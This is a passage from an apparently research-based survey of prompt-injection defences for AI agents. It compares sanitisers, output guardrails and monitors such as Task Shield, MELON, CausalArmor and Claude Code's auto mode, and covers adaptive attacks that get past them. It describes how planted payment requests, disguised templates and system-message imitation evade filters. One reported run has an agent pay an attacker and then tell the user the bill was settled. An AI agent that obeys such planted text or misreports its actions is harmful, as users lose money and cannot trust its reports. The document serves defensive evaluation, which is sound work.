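The Minimizer loses utility when it removes or changes arguments that the task needs. In one test, the user wanted the highest-rated hotels in Paris and London within a budget, and the agent asked a tool for the prices of four hotels it had found. The Minimizer is meant to shorten the arguments, but it replaced those hotels with four famous ones, including the Ritz Paris and Claridge's, chosen as more likely to have high ratings. In a later call, it replaced another four names with "Paris Hotel" and "London Hotel".

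### Flaws in the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that the benchmarks are too easy and sometimes measure the wrong thing, so they do not take their own perfect scores as proof of security.

In some AgentDojo tasks, the injection replaces information that the user's task requires. One user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has overwritten the items and the amount, so even an agent that resists the attack cannot pay it. Other tasks have success checks that are too strict. When the user asks the agent to send a colleague an article summary, the check requires exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox, so an agent that sends the summary and then a second message fails.

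In a test with a different attack from the one in the table, correcting these faults raised the agent's utility under attack from 60.9 to 72.2 percent without a defence, but only from 68.0 to 72.6 percent with the Sanitizer. The Sanitizer's advantage in utility almost disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from faults in the benchmark. The Sanitizer still reduced attack success from 34.3 percent to almost zero. Without an attack, the agent completed 82.0 percent of the corrected tasks undefended and 67.1 percent with the Sanitizer.

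Agent Security Bench has a more serious flaw. It counts an attack as successful if the agent calls an attacker's tool, but it adds those tools to the set for each step even when the agent did not choose them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely, attack success on GPT-4o fell from about 70 percent to 9.3 percent, so most of the apparent successes were due to the benchmark's design. (Their summary gives the earlier figure as 73.6 percent, but their detailed results give that number for an agent with a simple defence and 67.5 percent for an undefended one.)

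The same benchmark measures utility by whether the agent called certain tools, in any order. Llama 3.3 70B got a perfect score by calling every available tool at each step. With the flaw corrected, the Sanitizer still reduced attack success from 9.3 to 2.6 percent, but attacks succeeded much less often without it than the original benchmark suggested.

### A staged attack on Slack tasks

To make a harder test, Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked AgentDojo's Slack tasks in three stages, moving to the next only if the last had failed. They began with a standard AgentDojo attack, then tried seven fixed templates that disguise the request as trustworthy data instead of relying on the usual signs of an injection. Finally, a language model given information about the defence revised the attack up to ten times, using feedback from failed attempts.

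The table shows the share of cases in which each stage produced a new success, in percent.

| Defence | Standard attack | Disguised templates | Adaptive attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0 | 64.0 | 3.5 | 75.5 |
| Sanitizer | 0.0 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 30.0 |

PromptArmor failed mainly against the fixed templates, so an attacker would not have needed to adapt to it. More than half of the Sanitizer's failures appeared only when the attacker adapted. A defence with a perfect score on the standard attack still failed in three cases out of ten.

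Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the Sanitizer did better because it rewrites the whole result and has to explain what it removed, so it depends less on what an injection looks like. PromptArmor deletes text only after recognising an injection. If it misses the injection, the agent receives the original text unchanged. The explanation is plausible, but the two systems also use different prompts, and the test came from the Sanitizer's designers. Wang and colleagues and Datta and colleagues also found that their own sanitisers outperformed PromptArmor, although Shi and colleagues had reported that PromptArmor resisted adaptive attacks.

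### Documents full of legitimate commands

The emails and chat messages in these tests are short, and few contain much official language, but contracts and regulations are full of sentences that say what somebody "shall" do. In *PARSE*, Pai (2026) suggests that CommandSans may mistake such sentences for instructions to an AI, because Das and colleagues did not train or test it on professional documents. Pai calls this a hypothesis and did not run CommandSans to test it.

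The classifier might not mistake a contract clause for an injection, because it learned to distinguish instructions for an AI from instructions for people, and a contract clause addresses people. But its poor results on code show that it can fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Pai did test other defences on professional documents, including company filings, federal regulations and medical abstracts. Each of the 122 tasks used up to 500 words of a real document and a planted request written in the field's vocabulary. A language model wrote both the tasks and the attacks, and no human checked them.

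Asking a model to paraphrase each document reduced attack success only from 25.4 to 24.6 percent. Utility fell from 91.8 to 82.8 percent because paraphrasing removed details. For example, a company's filing stated that a division's sales had risen by $116.9 million to $380.1 million and broke the increase down by source, but the paraphrase described "substantial revenue growth" without giving any figures. In Pai's earlier tests on synthetic documents, paraphrasing had cut the success of similar attacks by 55 to 84 percent.

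Pai's sanitiser, PARSE, tries to rewrite documents without losing their facts. A language model labels each sentence as factual, directive or a mixture, scores how likely it is to be an injection, and lists the facts in the document. Another model rewrites the suspicious sentences but has to keep every fact on the list. The system checks for missing facts and, if it finds any, tries once more. It uses this full procedure only for documents with a lot of directive language. The other 59 percent get a simple paraphrase, even though Pai found no evidence that paraphrasing works.

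PARSE had an attack success rate of 15.6 percent and a utility of 86.9 percent. Its improvement over no defence had a p-value of 0.014, which would normally count as significant, but Pai compared seven defences and so required a value below 0.0071. Spotlighting, which marks the document as untrusted without rewriting it, had an attack success rate of 18.9 percent and a higher utility, 92.6 percent. The difference in attack success is four tasks out of 122, so the case for rewriting professional documents is still weak.

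### The filter reads the attacker's text

A language model that cleans a tool result has to read the planted instruction, and it might obey it. Datta and colleagues warn that models often carry out an injected task when asked to paraphrase the text around it. The sanitising model has no tools, so it cannot send money itself, but it writes the text that the agent reads. An attacker who controls the sanitising model can therefore choose what the agent receives, and the agent has no other information about the original.

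A model that is vulnerable as an agent can still work well as a filter. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 fell for about 55 percent of attacks when it acted as an undefended agent, but missed only 0.13 percent of injected results when it served as the filter. This may be because a filter looks for instructions instead of carrying out a task. But those attacks were written for the agent, and results were much worse under the staged attack, which also targeted the filter.

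Das and colleagues chose a classifier that is too small to follow instructions. It can only keep or delete tokens, so an attacker may be able to fool it but can't make it write anything. Everything that reaches the agent was in the original, in the same order, which ordinary code could confirm. A sanitiser that writes a new copy doesn't guarantee this.

### Lost and false facts

Deletion can still remove important text. On SEP, a benchmark that mixes instructions into data, only 82 percent of the texts that CommandSans cleaned were identical to the originals without the injection. In the rest, it had deleted legitimate text or left part of the injection behind.

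Regeneration can also change a fact. To pay the electricity bill, the agent needs the account number exactly as the supplier wrote it, and if the sanitiser copies one digit wrong, the agent could send the £84 to somebody else. The invented hotel names show that such filters sometimes replace real details with plausible ones. If the rewrite is fluent, the user would see no sign of the error.

PARSE guards against such changes, but its safeguard can also protect a planted claim. If the model records the claim in its list of facts, the rest of the system works to preserve it. Pai acknowledges this weakness but did not test it.

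The problem also affects methods other than PARSE, because a false fact need not look like an instruction. Yu and colleagues describe a user who wants to pay a doctor, where the planted text gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address has the right format and is the kind of information the agent needs, so their method extracts it and passes it on. The agent then calls the tool the user intended, with the attacker's address as the recipient.

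If the stranger's email gives a false account number for the electricity company, a sanitiser that is given the user's task may keep the number because it looks relevant. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a sanitiser that counters one version of this trick with a fixed rule, removing any claim that a payee's account has changed, along with the new number. The rule would also remove a genuine notice that a supplier had changed banks, and the agent would then pay the old account.

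## What can output guardrails catch before an action takes effect?

A false account number that gets past the sanitiser does no harm until the agent uses it in a payment. An output guardrail can examine the payment after the agent proposes it and before the bank receives it.

Filters on incoming text look for instructions, so they struggle with a bill, which legitimately contains a request for payment. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking whether each action serves the user's intended tasks, rather than whether it is harmful. If the user asked only for a bill to be paid, a call that forwards the whole mailbox fails this test, however the email words the request. The approach also suits developers who rent a hosted model because, as *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) points out, they can restrict what the model does but cannot change what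 it believes.

### Checking the answer for secrets

An agent writes answers to the user as well as tool calls, and an answer can reveal private data. Card numbers, passwords and access keys have regular formats, so a program can find many of them by matching patterns. According to a teaching page from the college VIPS, such scanners run in milliseconds. Names and home addresses have no fixed format, so finding them usually requires a trained model. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that *guardscope* (2026) includes in its survey of guardrails, detects and redacts sensitive data passing to and from tools, so the same kind of scan can cover a tool call's arguments.

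Pattern matching can't show whether a disclosure is wrong. A user who asks for their own account number should get it, but sending it to a stranger is a leak. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a guardrail that takes the user's request into account. In one example, the user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the tool returns the temperature along with the user's bank balance. The guardrail flags the result because the balance has nothing to do with the weather.

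Uber's filter, which Pal and colleagues describe, compares the final answer with a written account of what the agent may say and do, including a ban on disclosing confidential information. The check has a median delay of 95 milliseconds. It doesn't inspect the steps before the answer, so by the time it reads that the agent has paid the bill, the £900 may be gone. (Links and images in an answer need a filter of their own, because displaying them can send data out.)

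### Comparing a call with the user's goal

To stop a payment, a guardrail has to examine the tool call that makes it. LlamaFirewall, Meta's free set of guardrails, combines Prompt Guard 2 with AlignmentCheck, which looks for signs that the agent has changed goals. Meta's *AlignmentCheck* describes how a language model, given a few worked examples, audits the agent's reasoning and actions against the user's stated objective. If the agent diverges from that objective, LlamaFirewall stops it.

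Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives an example in which an agent planning a beach holiday reads a planted instruction on a review site and starts to summarise the user's chat history to send to a stranger's server. AlignmentCheck halts the agent before it sends anything, because the summary is unrelated to planning a holiday.

According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article about the release, AlignmentCheck caught 83 percent of attacks in a private dataset, with a false alarm rate of 2.5 percent. On AgentDojo, LlamaFirewall cut the attack success rate from 17.6 to 1.7 percent. Prompt Guard 2 alone cut it to 3.3 percent, so AlignmentCheck probably stopped about half of the attacks that Prompt Guard 2 missed. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) call AlignmentCheck "still experimental" in *LlamaFirewall*, although Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production.

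OpenAI's guardrail makes a similar comparison before each tool call. On 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of them containing a misaligned action, the default judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, caught 98.6 percent of the misaligned actions at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano caught none at that rate. The default judge took a median of 1.5 seconds per check and the slowest took 5.9, so an agent that makes ten calls would wait between 15 seconds and a minute.

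These test cases were probably easy. In one, the user wants to schedule a meeting and the agent also looks up the user's bank accounts. A planted payment is harder to recognise when the user has asked for a payment.

### Task Shield and the electricity bill

Jia and colleagues turn the comparison into a score. Their system, Task Shield, uses a language model to extract the instructions from every message and keeps those from the user as a list of goals. For any other instruction or proposed call *e*, the model estimates how much it contributes to each goal *t*, from 0 to 1, and the system adds up the results:

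C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + … + c(e, tₙ).

An intermediate step can score highly too. If the user wants to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free counts as progress. When the total score is zero, Task Shield blocks the call and sends the agent an explanation of what was wrong, along with the user's goals. The agent can then try again.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the electricity bill in the email. A call that pays £84 into the supplier's account achieves the user's only goal, so it scores close to 1 and Task Shield allows it. If the stranger's text asks for £900 as the deposit on a flat, a call to pay it contributes nothing to paying the bill, so it scores 0 and Task Shield refuses it. The agent can then go back and pay the £84.

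The attack is harder to catch if the stranger presents the £900 as the electricity bill, because the call then appears to serve the user's goal. The judge has to detect that the email contains two amounts and two accounts, and identify which are genuine.

If the user said only "pay whatever the email says", the guardrail has almost nothing to compare the call with. Both payments do what the user asked. Jia and colleagues discuss a similar request, to complete a to-do list that includes paying the electricity bill. They treat the items as legitimate because the list makes the user's vague request specific. By the same reasoning, a payment that a stranger added to the email would also score above zero, so Task Shield would let it through.

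With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Task Shield reduced the attack success rate from 47.7 to 2.1 percent and raised utility under attack from 50.1 to 69.8 percent. Benign utility rose from 69.1 to 73.2 percent. The published rates imply that 13 attacks still succeeded, nine of them in the banking setting, where a planted payment can most easily pass for a requested one. Jia and colleagues don't report how much delay the defence adds. They say the cost of model calls limited them to one benchmark and one family of models.

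### Running the agent without the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks a tool call by running the agent a second time with the user's request hidden and seeing whether it makes the same call, rather than by asking a model to judge the call. The reasoning is that an agent hijacked by injected instructions will follow them even if it can't see the user's request.

At each step, the ordinary run proposes a call. The masked run receives everything the tools have returned so far, with a neutral prompt to summarise the material and carry out any instructions in it. If the material contains no instructions, the masked run should make no calls. MELON stores the calls it does make, because a hijacked agent may finish the user's task before starting on the attacker's. It then turns each call into a short description and represents the description as a vector, φ. If an ordinary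 call *c* and any stored call *h* satisfy

φ(c) · φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|) > 0.8,

MELON stops the agent, but a stored call alone does not raise an alarm, because the agent may have read the planted instruction and ignored it.

Across four kinds of static attack on GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.1 to 0.2 percent, while benign utility fell from 80.4 to 68.0 percent. For the strongest attack, MELON reduced the success rate from 51.0 to 1.0 percent. Utility under that attack also fell, from 54.1 to 32.9 percent, because MELON ends the whole task when it detects an attack.

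MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls. Zhu and colleagues expect little extra delay, because the two runs can happen at the same time. But when a later team tested MELON on two other models, tasks took 2.2 and 2.3 times as long as with no defence.

MELON raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues consider these genuine security risks, not mistakes. If the user said "pay whatever the email says", MELON would probably block both the correct payment and the planted one, because the masked run would make both. Task Shield would probably allow both, and neither defence can identify which payment the user would have wanted.

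Such requests may be common in practice. The AgentDyn benchmark from Li and colleagues includes helpful third-party instructions, so a defence that treats following outside instructions as a sign of attack is likely to perform poorly on it.

The word "provable" in the MELON paper's title refers to a proof for a version with many masked runs, each using a different neutral prompt. If the average similarity score is 0.3 for harmless calls and 0.7 for hijacked ones, and the threshold is 0.5, the chance of error with *n* runs is at most exp(−2n × 0.2²). For 100 runs this is about 0.0003. Zhu and colleagues give 0.00018, which doesn't match their formula. The bound assumes that the runs err independently, but an attack that one masked run misses may well get past the others for the same reason. Using 100 runs would also add 100 model calls at every step.

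### Measuring what drove the call

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure how much each piece of text contributed to a proposed call. Their system checks only what they call privileged actions, such as sending a message or making a payment, so an agent can search and read without delay. For each piece of text *X* in the conversation *C*, it calculates how much less likely the call *Y* becomes when *X* is removed:

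Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

Suppose the agent proposes the £900 payment with a probability of 0.8. The probability falls to 0.7 without the user's request and to 0.01 without the email. The user's request has an influence of log(0.8/0.7), or 0.13, and the email has an influence of log(0.8/0.01), or 4.4. CausalArmor's default rule flags any untrusted text with more influence than the user's request, so it flags the email.

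CausalArmor uses a sanitising model to clean the flagged text, and deletes the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it. It then lets the agent decide again instead of refusing the payment outright. Deleting the reasoning matters because the agent may already have accepted the attacker's claims and written them into its plan. Without the deletion, the average attack success rate rose from 0.3 to 1.8 percent.

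Many hosted models do not provide the probabilities the calculation needs, so Kim and colleagues use a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, instead. It processes all the shortened conversations in one batch. The table shows their results, in percent, against AgentDojo's standard attack. It includes PromptArmor, the sanitiser from Shi and colleagues, for comparison. The last column gives the time per task without an attack, relative to the undefended agent.

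| Agent | Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 53.6 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 1.0 |
| | MELON | 49.5 | 13.8 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| | PromptArmor | 41.2 | 41.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| | CausalArmor | 56.3 | 50.9 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 89.4 | 84.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| | MELON | 74.3 | 41.4 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| | PromptArmor | 74.2 | 74.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
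| | CausalArmor | 82.5 | 83.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The three defences stop almost the same share of attacks, but CausalArmor takes much less time and leaves the agent more useful because it calls the sanitiser only when it flags something. If it flagged most steps, it would take nearly as long as a sanitiser that always runs.

Kim and colleagues also tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, a benchmark in which an attacking model reads the conversation and plants text tailored to it in a shop's product catalogue. CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9 to 3.7 percent, while benign utility fell only from 73.6 to 71.0 percent.

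The agent can't know the electricity bill's £84 total or the supplier's account number without the email, so removing the email makes even the correct payment almost impossible. CausalArmor may therefore flag a genuine bill, even if the user wanted the email to determine the payment, and the sanitiser then has to keep the right details. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) warns that causal signals of this kind can make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

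In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, which is close to the hard case, the user tells the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions precisely. The notice announces a rent increase of 100, and an attacker has added a request for a separate transfer. The sanitiser removed the transfer and kept the increase, and the agent went on to look up the scheduled rent payment in order to change it. When the agent's earlier reasoning was left in place, however, the agent sent the attacker's transfer even though the sanitiser had removed the request. CausalArmor can therefore stop the attacker's payment without blocking the legitimate one, provided that the planted request looks out of place to the sanitiser, which a stranger's £900 electricity bill might not.

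Kim and colleagues prove that over *T* steps with *m* possible malicious actions, the probability of a successful attack is at most T × m × exp(−(β + γ)). β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action once the untrusted text is gone, and γ measures how far the cleaned text favours the right action over a malicious one. With ten steps, five malicious actions and β + γ = 6, the bound is 12 percent. The proof assumes, but doesn't show, that the sanitiser works, meaning that γ is positive. An attack that spreads its influence over several texts might also go undetected, because CausalArmor removes only one text at a time.

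### Checking a plan before committing to it

The methods so far mostly assume that the tools themselves can be trusted. But an agent also reads each tool's description and error messages, where a dishonest supplier can plant instructions. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a defence against this, along with a benchmark of 959 attacks through tools.

VIGIL derives constraints from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything untrusted. For a travel request, these might permit payments to merchants but not to private individuals. A sanitiser rewrites tool descriptions and error messages as neutral statements of fact. The agent then explores several possible sequences of actions without carrying them out. A verifying model rejects any sequence that breaks the constraints or isn't needed to reach the user's goal. If a sequence is rejected, the agent backs up and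 tries another, and only an approved sequence takes effect.

With Qwen3-Max as the agent, VIGIL reduced the success rate of attacks through tools from 73.8 to 8.1 percent, while MELON reduced it only to 36.7 percent. The two performed about equally against AgentDojo's injections in emails and other data, with success rates of 0.3 percent for VIGIL and 0.2 percent for MELON. Much of VIGIL's protection against tool attacks came from its verifier, which checks actions before the agent commits to them. Without it, the success rate rose to 45.1 percent. VIGIL was weakest against malicious tools that advertised attractive features, where 24.0 percent of attacks succeeded. Choosing such a tool can look like a sensible way to do what the user asked.

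Even with VIGIL, the agent completed only 27.5 percent of user tasks during attacks through tools, compared with 16.0 percent without a defence. When there was no attack, VIGIL reduced task completion from 79.6 to 74.5 percent on Qwen3-Max but from 65.3 to 40.8 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Lin and colleagues attribute to a cautious verifier. They also warn that exploring many sequences can take a lot of computation, though VIGIL saves approved ones for reuse.

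According to the VIGIL paper, the defence is likely to have trouble with open-ended tasks whose goals depend on what the agent reads, such as "Pay whatever the email says". VIGIL sets its constraints before the agent reads the email, so they can't include the right amount or account.

### What the judge may read

A judge that reads the planted text can be manipulated by it, as a sanitiser can. Hiding the email that contains the text may not be enough if the judge still sees the agent's reasoning, which may repeat the attacker's justification. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that Task Shield is open to adaptive attacks because it relies on a language model.

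Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a permission system called auto mode. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*, a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks proposed actions without seeing tool results, which keeps text injected into those results away from the classifier. If it refuses three actions in a row, or twenty in total, the decision returns to the user. Anthropic exempts tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files.

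BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* adds that the classifier receives only the user's messages and the call, so it does not see the agent's explanations either. A fast filter checks each action, and anything it flags goes to a slower check that reasons before deciding. In the tests BestHub describes, the system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real internal requests. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic data leaks and 17 percent of 52 over-eager actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says the checks use a small number of extra tokens per call.

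Hiding the email protects the judge from injected instructions but also removes the facts it needs to distinguish a payment of £84 to the supplier from one of £900 to a stranger. A trusted record, such as a list of saved payees, would supply those facts, but ordinary code can check a payment against it without a judge.

*ToolFence* (2026) uses the term "within-tool injection" for attacks that use the tool the task requires and change only the recipient, amount or destination. A guardrail that checks only whether a payment is relevant will approve them, because the user did request a payment.

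### False answers

Some attacks need no tool call. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, and in about 73 percent of them the attacker achieved the goal through the agent's text, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON compares only the tool calls from its two runs, so it could not detect these attacks. Including the text in the comparison raised attack success on GPT-4o from 1.0 to 17.3 percent, because the two runs worded their answers differently even when they made the same malicious call. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a checker that tests tool calls against formal rules, acknowledges the same gap for attacks whose harm lies in the response.

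AlignmentCheck and Task Shield examine the agent's text, so they may catch an answer unrelated to the user's task. But a false answer can still be relevant. If the user asks for the electricity company's account number and the agent gives a stranger's, both checks may miss the error, and a scan for secrets is unlikely to remove a payee's number that the user asked for.

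## Do guardrails hold against an attacker who adapts to them?

Most of the low attack success rates that developers report for guardrails come from static attacks, which nobody revises when they fail. But a stranger who emails a request for £900 and isn't paid can reword the email and send it again.

A detector may flag all 100 injections in a test set because it has learned to recognise injections in general, or only because it has learned a few phrases they share. The second explanation is likely when the training data and the test set draw on the same well-known attacks, and an attacker who avoids the familiar phrases will then get through.

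Researchers encountered this problem years ago with adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Many published defences stopped existing attacks but failed against attacks designed to beat them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoDojo* that one study broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. A designer's failure to break their own defence is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

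Defences for language models also weaken when attackers adapt. The Sanitizer's failure rate rose from zero to 30 percent under a staged attack, and searching for substitute markers mostly overcame the removal of control tokens. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covers jailbreaks, not injections, found that static disguises almost always failed against Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive.

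### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. For each defence, they chose the attackers they thought most likely to succeed from four kinds: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search and people. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers that proposed them had reported success rates near zero.

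They tested the filters on 80 cases from AgentDojo's office, Slack and travel settings. The table gives the results for automated search. All figures are percentages except the number of attempts. The first four columns of figures are for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Utility | Static attack | Search | Median attempts | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 30 | 100 | 13 | 75 |
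| Protect AI | 39.2 | 15 | 90 | 30 | 81 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 72.2 | 26 | 94 | 21 | 75 |
| PIGuard | 39.2 | 0 | 71 | 46 | 49 |
| Model Armor | 58.8 | 28 | 90 | 22 | 56 |
| MELON | 57.7 | 0 | 89 | 20 | 71 |

The search columns show the share of cases where the attacker found at least one working text within 800 attempts. The static attack had only one text per case, so part of the gap between the columns comes from more attempts rather than adaptation. The median covers only the cases where the search succeeded.

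PIGuard resisted best, but it nearly halved the agent's utility. Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor had little effect even on the static attack. On GPT-5 Mini the static attack never worked, with or without a filter, yet the search succeeded in 75 percent of cases against the undefended agent. A developer who had run only the static test would have concluded that this agent needed no defence. (Protect AI's 81 percent doesn't mean that the filter helped the attacker, because Nasr and colleagues excluded some of the attacker's goals when they tested it.)

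MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden, relies partly on the attacker not knowing about the second run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76 percent of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and in 95 percent when the attacker knew its design. Keeping the design secret therefore helped a little, but even then MELON gave much less protection than it had seemed to offer.

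Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, which deletes reserved markers and trains the model to ignore instructions in data. Their reinforcement-learning attacker tried to make the model print a chosen phrase and succeeded in every case tested, compared with 58 percent for the strongest attack in the StruQ paper. Most of the attacker's attempts imitated a system message. AgentDojo's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2 percent against Meta-SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist injections. The search attack raised that rate to 96 percent.

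People were better attackers than the search. In 29 cases where Nasr and colleagues could compare the two, the search succeeded in 69 percent, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. The people had an advantage, since hundreds of them may have tried a case that the search attempted once. But even the best single participant among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 percent.

### AutoDojo and PISmith

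Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for attacks on filters, the detector's confidence scores. Someone attacking an agent by email has neither. Ma and colleagues therefore built AutoDojo, a benchmark with a much weaker attacker. This attacker is a language model that writes new injections without knowing which defence the agent has. It learns only how many worked, and gets six rounds for each target.

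The next table shows attack success rates, in percent, on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel tasks. Each cell gives the rate for the static attack, then the rate for AutoDojo's attack. DataFilter is the rewriting sanitiser from Wang and colleagues.

| Defence | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 / 52.4 | 50.4 / 34.7 | 22.6 / 16.5 | 6.9 / 8.7 | 0.3 / 1.8 |
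| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.2 / 49.4 | 41.9 / 30.1 | 21.3 / 16.5 | 3.6 / 5.1 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 / 28.0 | 0.0 / 4.6 | 0.0 / 10.5 | 0.0 / 5.1 | 0.0 / 0.8 |
| Protect AI | 7.2 / 15.4 | 4.6 / 6.4 | 4.6 / 7.2 | 3.1 / 2.8 | 2.8 / 1.3 |
| DataFilter | 12.6 / 33.4 | 14.4 / 26.5 | 2.3 / 14.7 | 0.8 / 4.6 | 0.0 / 1.5 |

PIGuard stops every static attack on all five models, but some AutoDojo attacks succeed on each of them. It still stops a good share of these adaptive attacks, though it lowers benign utility by between a third and a half. On the larger DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard also stopped every static attack, while AutoDojo succeeded 8.2 percent of the time and benign utility fell from 89.5 to 54.4 percent.

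AutoDojo sometimes does worse than the static attack, mostly where the defence is weak. Ma and colleagues required it to produce a new text every time, even when an old one worked better. A real attacker could reuse the old one, so the higher figure in each cell better reflects what an attacker could achieve. Ma and colleagues also ran each test only once, so the small differences are unreliable.

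One of their recorded runs closely resembles the electricity bill case. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and an attacker who controls the file's contents wants the money sent elsewhere. PIGuard removed the static injection, and the attack failed. The adaptive version contained no sentence that read as an instruction to an AI, so PIGuard passed it on unchanged. The agent paid the attacker and told the user that the bill was settled.

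AutoDojo's success also depended on how much of the action the user left to the material the agent reads. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, it succeeded 17.3 percent of the time when the user specified the whole action, 31.1 percent when the agent had to look up details such as the amount or the payee, and 54.2 percent when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, and the pattern disappeared on one group of tasks in AgentDyn. Still, the pattern is consistent with the difficulty that output guardrails have with requests like "pay whatever the email says". CaMeL, which restricts tool calls instead of trying to recognise injections, had the lowest adaptive attack success rates in the study, at 1.8 percent or less on every model.

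*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write injections. Against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, static attacks succeeded 4 to 7 percent of the time on average across 13 sets of questions and documents. PISmith's injections succeeded 87 percent of the time on a single attempt, and almost always within ten attempts.

Yin and colleagues then tested seven other defences on a small Qwen model, including PromptArmor, DataFilter, PIGuard and the first Prompt Guard. None resisted the attack while keeping the model useful. The defences that resisted best did so by blocking harmless text as well.

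On AgentDojo, PISmith's single-attempt success rate was 62 percent against GPT-4o mini, 64 percent against GPT-4.1 nano and 24 percent against GPT-5 nano. The best static attack's rates were 23, 20 and 2 percent, respectively. Training PISmith on more varied tasks raised its rate against GPT-5 nano to 52 percent, so the original 24 percent reflected the attacker's training as much as the model's resistance. All of these models are small, and most are old.

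### Public competitions

Competitions provide evidence on larger models, though they mostly test the models rather than separate guardrails. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses a month-long competition in 2025 in which participants made about 2 million attack attempts. According to the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, they successfully attacked every agent and caused about 60,000 policy violations. The organiser, the security company Gray Swan, reported success rates of about 1.5 to 6.5 percent, depending on the model.

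*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition focused on indirect injection, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against tool-calling agents (4.8 percent) than against agents that write code (2.5 percent) or operate a computer through its screen (3.1 percent).

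The number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts for every model. Participants kept finding ways to attack even Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, though they broke it in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, so the success rates don't predict harm in ordinary use, and Dziemian and colleagues treat them as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. However, the rates include beginners' failures, which lower them, and a few skilled people contributed a large share of the successes.

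Dziemian and colleagues also took attacks that had succeeded on one model and replayed them on others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on the other models. None of the replayed attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, succeeded on Opus 4.5. Attacks developed against a strong model are therefore more likely to work on a weak one than the reverse.

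The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation took part in the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that security tests have to keep changing, because attackers keep finding new methods and tailoring them to particular targets.

### Why filters leave openings

A filter and an agent have different training and usually different information, so some texts that the filter classifies as harmless still make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. An attacker needs to find only one such text. Nasr and colleagues observed that many of their successful texts showed no obvious harmful intent. A detector would have to raise far more false alarms on ordinary texts to flag these out of context. Adding detectors didn't solve the problem, because the researchers' attacks also got past several guardrails at once.

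An input guardrail also judges a text before the agent processes it. The harm may appear only when the agent translates the text, combines it with other documents or interprets it in light of the user's request. In AutoDojo's bill-payment run, the false bill looked ordinary on its own but became dangerous when the agent read it together with a request to pay the bill.

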